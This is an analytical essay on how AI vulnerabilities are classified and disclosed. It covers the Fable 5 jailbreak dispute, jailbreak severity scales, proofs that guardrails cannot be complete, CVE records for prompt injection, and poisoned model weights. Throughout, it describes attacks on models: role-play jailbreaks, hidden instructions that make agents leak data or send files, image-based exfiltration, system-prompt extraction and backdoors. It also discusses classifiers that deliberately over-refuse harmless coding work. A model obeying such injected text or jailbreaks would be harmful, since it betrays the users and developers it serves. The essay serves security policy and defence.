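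Amazon told administration officials about the finding on Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said publicly only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the government had requested this test.

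On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported. The legal ground was the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, and the department had never used these powers before, according to HEAL Security. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That suspension cut short 0DIN's test of Fable 5.

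The public heard the government's account mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated". An official said the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

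If a guardrail is the only thing keeping the public from using a model's exceptionally dangerous ability, officials may reasonably treat even a small breach as a warning about larger ones. A small breach in a weaker model's guardrail would matter less.

Anthropic said the breach exposed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" used to find a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass, and argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Someone close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

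Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. It adds that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the 12 June statement hadn't mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic tested on this task, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

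Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls by 15 June. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris went further and wrote that the Amazon technique was "not a guardrail bypass", because finding, fixing and testing are everyday work for defenders. Kahn pointed out, however, that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weak points.

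The public evidence favours Anthropic on the main factual question, whether the jailbreak released Mythos-level abilities. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper, and most signatories of the open letter had not seen it.

### Why Anthropic called the case borderline

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these refusals a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It considered the Amazon technique a borderline case that got into this margin but did not reach anything the classifiers were meant to protect.

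A guardrail can block answers that the policy it enforces would allow, which weakens the argument from promised protection. Similarly, a museum might put a rope two metres from a painting to stop people from touching it, and a visitor can step over the rope without touching the painting. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the developer considers the refused answer dangerous.

The same reasoning could let a developer excuse almost any jailbreak after the fact by saying it reached only the margin. Publishing a list of what the guardrail should protect would prevent this, and Anthropic did so after it restored Fable 5. The list classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers only partly block, and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects them to block.

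Most of the Amazon finding fits the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration seems to fit the other category, even if it was simple enough for Haiku to write. By the list's wording, the guardrail failed at something it was supposed to do, although the failure seems to have given attackers nothing new.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This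 wording leaves open whether the original risk was serious. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress the controls had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders. The company acknowledged that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she called the result "friendly fire".

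### Anthropic's four criteria

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale has four criteria:

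- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks that the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs, once they know the technique, to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score.

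If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This protects finders from a developer that accepts the scores and then plays down the total, but not from one that sets the capability gain at zero.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same output would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

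The scale is only for cyberattacks, so applying it to the drug recipe (A) requires some adaptation. The result depends on whether the recipe is available elsewhere:

| Criterion | The recipe is easy to find elsewhere | The model adds practical help that is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Above zero, and high if it would speed up a trained chemist |
| Breadth | Not scored | Zero for one drug, higher if the role-play works for other drugs or weapons |
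| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, because one simple role-play is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full, because role-play jailbreaks are common knowledge |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | Low or above |

CJS-0 seems the better guess, because nothing in the invented case suggests that the chemist reveals more than someone could find in a library. 0DIN's drug tests, by contrast, would score the same answer regardless of whether the recipe is already public.

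Measuring the gain against other models makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the world's risk, but it also means that a jailbreak counts as less serious once a competitor releases a model with weaker guardrails. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the comparison includes jailbroken versions of competitors' models. If it does, a jailbreak that works on eight services, like the first one in CERT/CC's April note, could score zero on each, because the other seven would give the same answer. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks in its note more dangerous because they worked on many services. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic avoided this problem by claiming that the other models needed no bypass.

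The criteria also leave out what the jailbroken model can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the same jailbreak could be trivial in a customer-service chatbot and disastrous in a model that can act on a company's live systems.

### AIVSS and control of the scales

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) focuses more on what a system can do. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and deals mainly with AI agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and that version was still current in mid-2026.

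OWASP bases the system on an "amplification principle", which holds that an agent increases a risk. It applies this principle to ten kinds of risk, such as misuse of tools and manipulation of an agent's goals. According to the security company Spektion, the calculation starts with a CVE's CVSS score, adds a score for the agent's own risks, and adjusts for the threat and existing defences.

AIVSS would therefore suit the stolen files (C) much better than the drug recipe. The recipe would probably have no CVE ID to start from. Someone could calculate a CVSS score without one, but CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the recipe damages none of them. The agent part of the formula would also add little to the score for a chatbot that only writes text.

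Neither scale is finished. Anthropic still describes CJS as an early draft, takes comments by email and has not handed the scale to an independent body. The OWASP project has its own leaders and a review board that, according to OWASP, provides "strategic guidance and expert oversight". Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, CISA and MITRE, as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

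Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to own it. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The argument is still a good one, because the grade depends heavily on the capability gain, which the developer is often best placed to measure.

### The proof that guardrails can't be complete

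A severity scale is based on the assumption that jailbreaks will keep happening. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has tried to prove that they must. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST presented the result as showing that conventional security models can never make AI "completely unassailable".

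Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a procedure that confirms a statement when it has a valid proof. Suppose *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a number of bits. The proof concerns the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n*", and has five steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of *n* bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
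3. Imagine a search program that works through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms the statement for some *x*. It then prints that *x*.
4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code, *c*, and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. When *n* is a million, that is only about 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, *c* + log₂ *n* is less than *n*.
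5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* would print *x* just after the checker had confirmed that no such program exists. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the five steps don't establish this. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without confirming it. A guardrail that refused everything would stop every forbidden prompt, so the conclusion needs at least one more assumption, that the guardrail must let acceptable prompts through.

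*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a more direct argument about agents that run programs. Suppose an agent runs program P and, if P finishes, runs a dangerous program Q. The agent is safe only if P never finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can predict this for every program (the halting problem). The paper also uses Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can always tell whether a program behaves in a given way. A filter therefore can't block every program that behaves dangerously and allow all the others.

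Even given that result, a filter can stop everything dangerous if it also stops some harmless programs. Anthropic deliberately moved in that direction with its safety margin, which causes extra refusals during routine coding.

Real systems have limited memory and prompt length, so arguments that assume no such limits don't fully apply to them. Franco and Gershenson show that even with these limits, the safety question can be answered in principle but the answer is impractical to compute. Vassilev makes a similar point about prompts, which can now be so long that nobody could test every possible one.

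### Does one jailbreak count if nobody can stop them all?

Even if the general conclusion is right, a particular jailbreak can still be a flaw. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can find every bug in every program, but the CVE Program still assigns tens of thousands of IDs a year, and nobody accepts "all software has bugs" as a reason to reject a report.

A better reason to reject a bypass report would be that it identifies nothing separate to fix, but whether that is true varies from case to case. Vassilev himself recommends adding newly discovered adversarial prompts to the rules, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block almost every use of the Amazon technique. However, a guardrail fix may be so narrow that the next rewording defeats it, or so broad that it blocks useful work, whereas a good patch for ordinary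 software rarely takes anything away from honest users.

The impossibility results matter more for what a developer can promise. If nobody can build a useful guardrail that never fails, users can't reasonably treat "it will never fail" as an unwritten policy. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, so a narrow jailbreak didn't mean the company had broken a promise.

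Developers can still make narrower promises and break them. A company might claim that its filter checks the whole of every message, that a blocked prompt will get no answer, or that a known technique fails 99 times in 100. A finder can test each claim, and a jailbreak that disproves one reveals a specific failure. Time Bandit comes close to this, because ChatGPT answered prompts that it had just removed. Unless the developer had claimed that role-play would not work, the drug recipe (A) shows only that the model's general tendency to refuse wasn't strong enough on this occasion.

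## Is the flaw in the model or in the software around it?

The drug recipe (A) doesn't depend on a mistake in any program. The chatbot passed the user's words to the model correctly, and the model answered when its developer wanted it to refuse. This case fits poorly with NVIDIA's claim that CVE IDs belong to frameworks and applications, but it fits 0DIN's rule that a model bug must be in the model rather than the software around it. The flaws that CNAs have recorded mostly fit NVIDIA's claim. But CNAs' rules already favour software, so the details of the records are better evidence than their number.

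### What the counts can show

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: Non-AI, AI Supply Chain and Adversarial AI. Some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. About 1.57% of the records, roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, which includes the software used to build and run models. The remaining third, about 670 records, involved attacks on AI itself.

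The two-thirds support NVIDIA's position, but the remaining third doesn't contradict it, because the categories describe the kind of attack, not the part at fault. A prompt injection that makes an application leak data would presumably be classed as Adversarial AI even if the application's programmers made the mistake.

AI records are so rare that even a low error rate in sorting could also change the result. If the agents had wrongly put 0.5% of the non-AI records in the adversarial category, those mistakes would account for about 630 entries, nearly the whole category. Maugeri recommends that future work use full advisories as well as the CVE entries. The study also matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and found that some kinds of attack were underrepresented. These may be rare, or CNAs may not assign IDs to them.

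Other counts differ mostly because they define "AI-related" differently. The security company Trend Micro counted about 1,600 AI-related CVEs in 2024 and more than 2,100 in 2025, according to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*. Fluency Security counted four for 2024, all prompt injections, because it included only AI frameworks and their implementations.

Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* is more useful here because it breaks CVEs down by product. Expel, another security company, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and examines ten products closely. Nine are software tools or platforms. The tenth is Claude, with 50 CVEs, but Expel places the exposure "entirely in the agentic tooling layer", and updating Claude Code fixes all three of Expel's examples. The article gives inconsistent totals for some products, so those totals are approximate.

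None of these counts could have found many flaws in models. OpenAI's policy, for example, keeps jailbreaks out of the CVE list, so any count based on that list will miss them.

### Prompt injections that developers accepted

GitLab makes a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in "issues", some of which are private. The flaw recorded as CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) reproduces the CVE record, which lists GitLab's Enterprise Edition as the affected product and versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first with a fix.

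The record doesn't describe the change, and its links to GitLab's own notes and the finder's report require permission to open. But customers got the fix by installing a new version of GitLab, so GitLab probably changed how its software handled untrusted text, or what the model could access, rather than the model's tendency to follow instructions.

Microsoft accepted a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak the user's data. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* dates the publication of the flaw's ID, CVE-2025-32711, to 11 June 2025. The ID belongs to Copilot, not to the language model inside it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so outsiders have no new version to compare with the old one. It could have retrained the model, filtered the email's text or blocked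 the route by which the data left.

MITRE's CWE list has an entry for prompt injection, number 1427. An earlier listing, *CWE 1427*, had seven CVE records that cited it, all for applications. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* now has 29. These three records show the range:

| CVE ID | Affected product | What prompt injection allowed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
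| CVE-2026-46580 | Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors | Leaking data or running commands, in combination with other features | 1.71.0 |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI programming tool | Running commands, through instructions in a project file | 2.53.0 |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant | Revealing the system prompt | None listed |

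DeepSeek-Reasonix is a program, not a model, despite its name, and its record places the flaw in a single function in the code. The OpsTree record is relevant to the hidden instructions (B). VulnCheck, the CNA that assigned the ID, treated the disclosure of internal instructions as a vulnerability, although the record doesn't mention a password. It rated the flaw medium severity and reasoned that the instructions would help someone design further attacks.

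The Theia editor is an example of how an application can stop an attack without a better model. According to GCVE, one chain of attacks leaked data through images in the chat. In such attacks, the injected text makes the model display an image whose web address contains the stolen data, and fetching the image sends that data to the attacker's server. If the editor doesn't fetch images from unknown addresses, the data isn't sent, even though the model still follows the injected text.

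However, the same model can still follow instructions in hidden text in another product. GCVE lists another prompt injection flaw in GitLab, CVE-2026-96893, which affected versions 19.1 to 19.4. This flaw may be in an unrelated feature, but it suggests that each route for prompt injection needs its own fix.

### How MITRE describes the cause

MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* places the weakness in the product that builds the prompt. The product uses outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes this as a form of command injection, the same broad family as the SQL injection in NVIDIA's analogy.

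The rest of the entry is less helpful to NVIDIA. MITRE explains that models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot recognise malicious ones. The causes it lists include training that doesn't account for malicious input, and the remedies include training and fine-tuning. On this description, the application and the model can both contribute to the same flaw.

MITRE's first example is a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker types one entry's number followed by an instruction to write a poem about parrots, and the model writes it. MITRE's fix is to accept only CWE numbers, which works because the program never needs any other text. The agent in the stolen-files case (C) has to read whatever the web page contains, so its developer can't use the same fix. MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective, which seems right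 for the first program but optimistic for the agent.

The other example is close to (B). An agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user gets it to repeat the token. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse such requests, which works only if the model follows it. MITRE then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

MITRE also warns that the prompt injection entry may be the wrong one for jailbreaks, or for injections from outside sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, because their root cause may be a different weakness. The entry may therefore not fit (C), in which the instructions come from a web page. CNAs sometimes cite another entry alongside it. The Theia record, for example, also cites the weakness of including functionality from an untrusted source.

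In April 2026, MITRE grouped this entry with three others in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

- **CWE-1039:** an automated recogniser doesn't handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- **CWE-1426:** a product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces.
- **CWE-1427:** a product builds prompts in a way that allows prompt injection.
- **CWE-1434:** a product runs a model with settings that cause too many errors.

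All four describe a product that uses a model. In an NVIDIA example that fits the recogniser entry, an image model reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of changes too small to notice. NVIDIA doesn't consider this a vulnerability in the model, but MITRE can still call it a weakness in a product that relies on the model without handling such inputs.

Of the 17 entries in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, 13 are general software weaknesses that are common in AI products, such as missing permission checks. None of the 17 is specifically about bias or poisoned training data.

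CWE-1426 could be broad enough to cover a chatbot that lets a drug recipe through, because it requires the output to match the product's intended "security, content, or privacy policy". Case (A) then fits the list of weaknesses as a failure to check the answer, even if a CNA refuses it a CVE ID. Such a check would help the employer in the résumé case (E) less, because any single ranking can look reasonable.

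MITRE hasn't settled where AI flaws belong. It notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from ordinary software weaknesses, but that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. It describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether from design, code, configuration or learned data. That description could include a weakness in a model, but MITRE hasn't yet written an entry for one.

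### Code that arrives with a model

NVIDIA's claim is strongest for files like the one in (D). Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found libraries that ran a model's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it) as code. An attacker could add code to the metadata of a popular model and share the altered copy. Unit 42 had found no real attacks by December 2025. It notified vendors including NVIDIA, which issued a CVE ID.

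HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* describes a similar problem in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications. A logged-in user with permission to update a collection could point the database to a malicious model on Hugging Face, and the server would run the model's code. HiddenLayer lists the flaw under ChromaDB, although the harmful code came with the model. The ID in the Keras case also went to the library that loaded the file.

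Even when people agree that a flaw is in a framework, the framework's maintainer may not accept the report. Cato Networks (2026) reported model-loading flaws to NVIDIA and to the Meta team that handles security for PyTorch, a widely used framework. NVIDIA took almost five months to accept its report, and the flaw then received a CVE ID. Meta closed the PyTorch report as out of scope after about five weeks.

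### Poisoned weights and the missing CVE

NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve its own ID. According to ThreatCluster, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated a backdoor in July 2026 that could let an attacker run code remotely, using ten training examples and less than $100. Other software presumably has to act on the model's output for the attack to work. Limiting that software could contain the damage, but users would still need to remove the poisoned model file.

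Expel lists a CVE ID for malicious code embedded in Trivy, a security scanner, with the versions that users should move to. A CVE record for a poisoned model could likewise identify the bad file and a clean replacement. The record would be harder to keep complete, because anyone can train a downloaded model further and publish the result under another name, possibly with the backdoor intact.

No CVE record appears to name a trained model as the affected product, although inconsistent product names in the catalogue could hide an exception. CVE-2019-20634, an early record cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), comes close. Researchers used the scores that Proofpoint's email filter added to messages to build a copy of the model behind it, then studied the copy to learn what the filter would let through. The flaw exposed information about a model, but the record names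 Proofpoint's product. NVIDIA would probably agree with that choice, since it blames this kind of copying on services that reveal too much detail.

The lack of CVE IDs for models is weak evidence that models have no flaws of their own. Someone who finds a flaw and wants an ID has good reason to name the application instead of the model, because CNAs are used to products with version numbers and maintainers. The lack of IDs does show that NVIDIA's one exception remains largely theoretical, even though the CVE rules already let a CNA treat a maliciously modified product as vulnerable.

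### One report or many

Whether a flaw is attributed to the model or the application matters most when different companies make them. Suppose 20 software firms sell résumé-screening products built on the same model, and the model scores résumés partly by the applicant's name. If only applications can count as flawed, a finder has to test 20 products and report to 20 firms, and each firm has to design its own correction. If the model can count as flawed, the finder can send one report to the model's maker.

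How much that one report helps depends on how the maker distributes the model. If the maker hosts it, a new version can reach all 20 products at once. If the firms downloaded the weights, each has to replace its copy, and somebody has to know which products contain it. Finding those products is already difficult with ordinary software. At the forum the CVE Program held in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that include it.

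*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considered what would happen if machine-learning algorithms could receive CVE IDs. Versions of an algorithm would share an ID unless their fixes were independent, just as one ID can cover several versions of a web browser. By the same logic, one ID could cover a family of models if a single change in training would fix them all.

CNAs have assigned CVE IDs for prompt injection one application at a time. Under the CVE rules on shared functions, this implies that each developer could have built its product safely. That implication seems fair for the Theia images, but less so for a product whose whole purpose is to act on text from strangers.

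A flaw in a model may also have no complete fix, and the case for an embargo is weaker when no patch is coming. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reports that experts who discussed this problem didn't agree on whether or how disclosure should change. Early notice would at least let each of the 20 firms add its own safeguards, some of which would still be useful after the maker improved the model.

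### Changing one part at a time

A practical way to locate a flaw is to change one part of the system and see whether the problem goes away. For the model file that runs code (D), converting the weights to a format that holds no code removes the danger, and the model works as before. The fault is therefore in the format or the loader, as NVIDIA claims.

The claim also explains most of the stolen-files case (C). If the agent has to ask before it sends files to a new address, a careful user can stop the theft even if the model obeys every hidden instruction. A different model might resist this web page but obey instructions on the next one. The model's obedience is part of the cause, but the agent's developer gave the model access to the files and the means to send them.

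The drug recipe (A) gives the opposite result. The same model in a different chat program will probably still play the retired chemist, while another model in the original program might refuse. The application could check answers before showing them, as CWE-1426 implies, and for a hosted chatbot the same company is responsible for both the model and the application. But anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can run it without that check. In that case, under NVIDIA's claim, there is nobody to receive the report, because no application is faulty and the model's behaviour doesn't count as a flaw.

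An employer could fix part of the résumé case (E) by removing names before the résumés reach the model. The model might still respond to a school or club that suggests the same background, and the same preference would affect every other employer that used the model. NVIDIA could fairly reply that its claim is about CVE IDs and that bias belongs in a different catalogue. But an entry in AVID wouldn't oblige the model's maker to act, so each employer would still have to discover the problem for itself.

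## Who decides when an intermediary and a developer disagree?

Suppose the theft in the stolen-files case (C) happens to a real user, and the agent's developer says nothing is wrong because the user gave the agent permission to read and send files. A bounty programme can still pay the finder, and a database can still list the finding. But a CVE ID should mean the same thing to everyone who uses it, so the CVE Program has a procedure for settling the disagreement.

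### The right of first refusal

Anyone who wants a CVE ID must first ask the CNA "with the most appropriate scope". That CNA has the first chance to assign one, which the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. If the agent's developer is a CNA, it usually holds this right. The next step after a refusal depends on whether the finding is already public.

If the reported flaw is public, the developer has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, doesn't reply, or has already announced that it won't assign IDs in such cases, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another CNA, or a CNA of last resort such as MITRE, to assign an ID. This must happen within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal.

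While a finding is still private, nobody steps in automatically. If the developer denies that there is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure, which starts with the CNA that rejected the finding. Since August 2026, if the developer admits the vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an ID, another CNA that asked for the ID can assign it or pass the request to a CNA of last resort, without a dispute.

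This gives finders a reason to publish the hidden instructions from (C), even though doing so shows thieves how to steal files. A finder who publishes them gets a ruling from a Root, while one who keeps quiet has to argue with the developer first.

The 72-hour limit is also weaker than it looks. According to the CVE Program's minutes of a January 2026 Board discussion, the 72 hours should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when a report arrives, as is widely believed. The August rules still don't specify this. The Board's reading is hard to apply to a developer that never replies, because that developer never determines whether a vulnerability exists.

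### Appeals and the "disputed" tag

The policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted for disputes has five steps:

1. The person who objects sends written reasons to the CNA, with evidence such as engineering findings.
2. The CNA acknowledges them within three business days.
3. The CNA applies the programme's rules and decides within another five business days. It can take longer, but after an extension of more than 15 business days the objector can go to the Root.
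4. An objector who rejects the decision can appeal to the Root and then to a Top-Level Root, which oversees other Roots. Each follows the same procedure.
5. The Council of Roots can hear a final appeal. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

According to a notice reposted by Patch Control (2025), the programme updated this policy in August 2025 with clearer guidelines and an official definition of "Adjudicator", so some details may have changed.

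Developers can use the same steps to object to an ID that someone else has assigned. MITRE says disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether to publish one.

When neither side can prove its case, the CNA can keep the record and add a "disputed" tag with an explanation, which members of the CVE Program must show whenever they display the record. The 2022 policy gives the example of a finder who reports a vulnerability and a developer who believes the technology is "behaving as intended". The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast from the programme. Rejecting a record, by contrast, withdraws it.

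Few CVE records have the "disputed" tag. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 120 among about 40,000 records with 2025 numbers. CNAs had rejected only 18 others from that year after a dispute. Disputes over 2024 records ended in rejection more often, with 82 rejected and 105 left tagged. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are fine, or because the process is so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. His figures can't include finders who gave up without getting an ID, because their reports have no published record.

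The CVE Program's Board discussed permanently disputed records on 1 October 2025. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions. Others preferred to leave both views on the record, so that users could decide what to do in their own circumstances. The minutes don't record a choice between the two, but the Board asked a working group to list all open disputes for possible resolution.

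Leaving both views in place makes sense when customers run the software themselves, because a bank, for example, can check whether its own network exposes the disputed feature. It is less useful for a hosted chatbot, because users can't inspect the system or change its settings, so knowing about the disagreement gives them little to act on.

### When the developer is also the CNA

A developer that becomes a CNA gains much control over its own records. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, became one a few years ago. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *a CVE dispute* that for security problems in curl "it is we who decides" whether to assign a CVE ID. He is right about most reports, though a finder can appeal. The project received its first dispute on 10 February 2026, about a report from two months earlier.

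When a developer that isn't a CNA refuses to request an ID, MITRE can act on the finder's request alone. If the developer is a CNA, the 2022 policy requires a CNA of last resort to confer with the developer before assigning an ID.

The difference is greater in the pilot for leading AI companies that want to assign IDs to flaws they discover in other people's products. Under the CVE Program's terms, they can publish a record 72 hours after contacting a supplier that isn't a CNA, if no other CNA has done so. They cannot assign an ID for a product whose supplier is a CNA. An AI company in the pilot that found a flaw in software distributed by OpenAI would therefore have to leave the ID to OpenAI or start a dispute.

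In return, the developer has to follow the programme's rules. The Board can revoke a CNA's status for serious or repeated failures, although this would be drastic for one questionable refusal. A Root can deal with smaller complaints. Red Hat, for example, lists a refusal to assign an ID to a vulnerability as one reason to complain to it about a CNA it oversees.

A developer's denial is not always final. In January 2026 the Board discussed a vendor CNA that had not initially considered a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE, which was acting as the Top-Level Root, and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't identify either CNA or show whether the vendor changed its mind.

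### Can OpenAI leave out server-side flaws?

OpenAI says it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", which may conflict with the CVE rule against deciding whether to assign an ID based only on the type of technology.

The two would conflict if OpenAI refused IDs for all server-side flaws because of where they occurred. If a bug on its servers exposed thousands of private conversations, OpenAI would break the rule by refusing an ID solely because of the bug's location. An ID would not be unusual, since Microsoft 365 Copilot's email flaw received one even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

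The statements are compatible if "generally" leaves room for exceptions, which seems the better reading. A CNA must not assign an ID to a vulnerability that nobody is going to disclose, and the rules do little to make it disclose a minor flaw that it has already fixed for everyone. Most server-side bugs probably fit that description. OpenAI could therefore refuse them IDs because disclosure would serve little purpose, and still assign one to a serious leak. It hasn't specified which server-side flaws would qualify for an ID.

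The policy may also help some finders. If a server-side flaw is already public, the policy arguably counts as an advance refusal, so the finder could go to a Root without waiting 72 hours, though the word "generally" makes that uncertain. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is more definite, so a finder with a public jailbreak would have a stronger claim to a ruling. The Root would then have to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the CVE definition, and it would probably rule against a finder of the drug recipe (A).

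### Ray and the missing check

Ray is an open-source framework from the company Anyscale that spreads AI work across many computers. People send it programs, called jobs, to run. By default, versions from 2023 didn't check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach Ray's control panel over a network could run commands on the computers and read the data stored there.

Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported the missing check to Anyscale on 28 August 2023, along with two other flaws. The researcher Bryce Bearchell independently reported it through huntr around the same time. Anyscale said the behaviour was by design, and huntr closed his reports on that basis. But MITRE assigned the same behaviour a vulnerability ID, CVE-2023-48022, and published it on 28 November.

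Bishop Fox notes that when Protect AI, which owned huntr, disclosed other flaws in Ray that November, it published an attack tool that relied on the missing check but didn't call the missing check a vulnerability.

Anyscale argued that it had told users, in Ray's documentation, not to use Ray outside a strictly controlled network. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* reports that the company considered the lack of authorisation an intended feature. This is a reasonable way to design some software. Ray's purpose is to run other people's code, and a customer who kept strangers off the network would also have kept them away from Ray.

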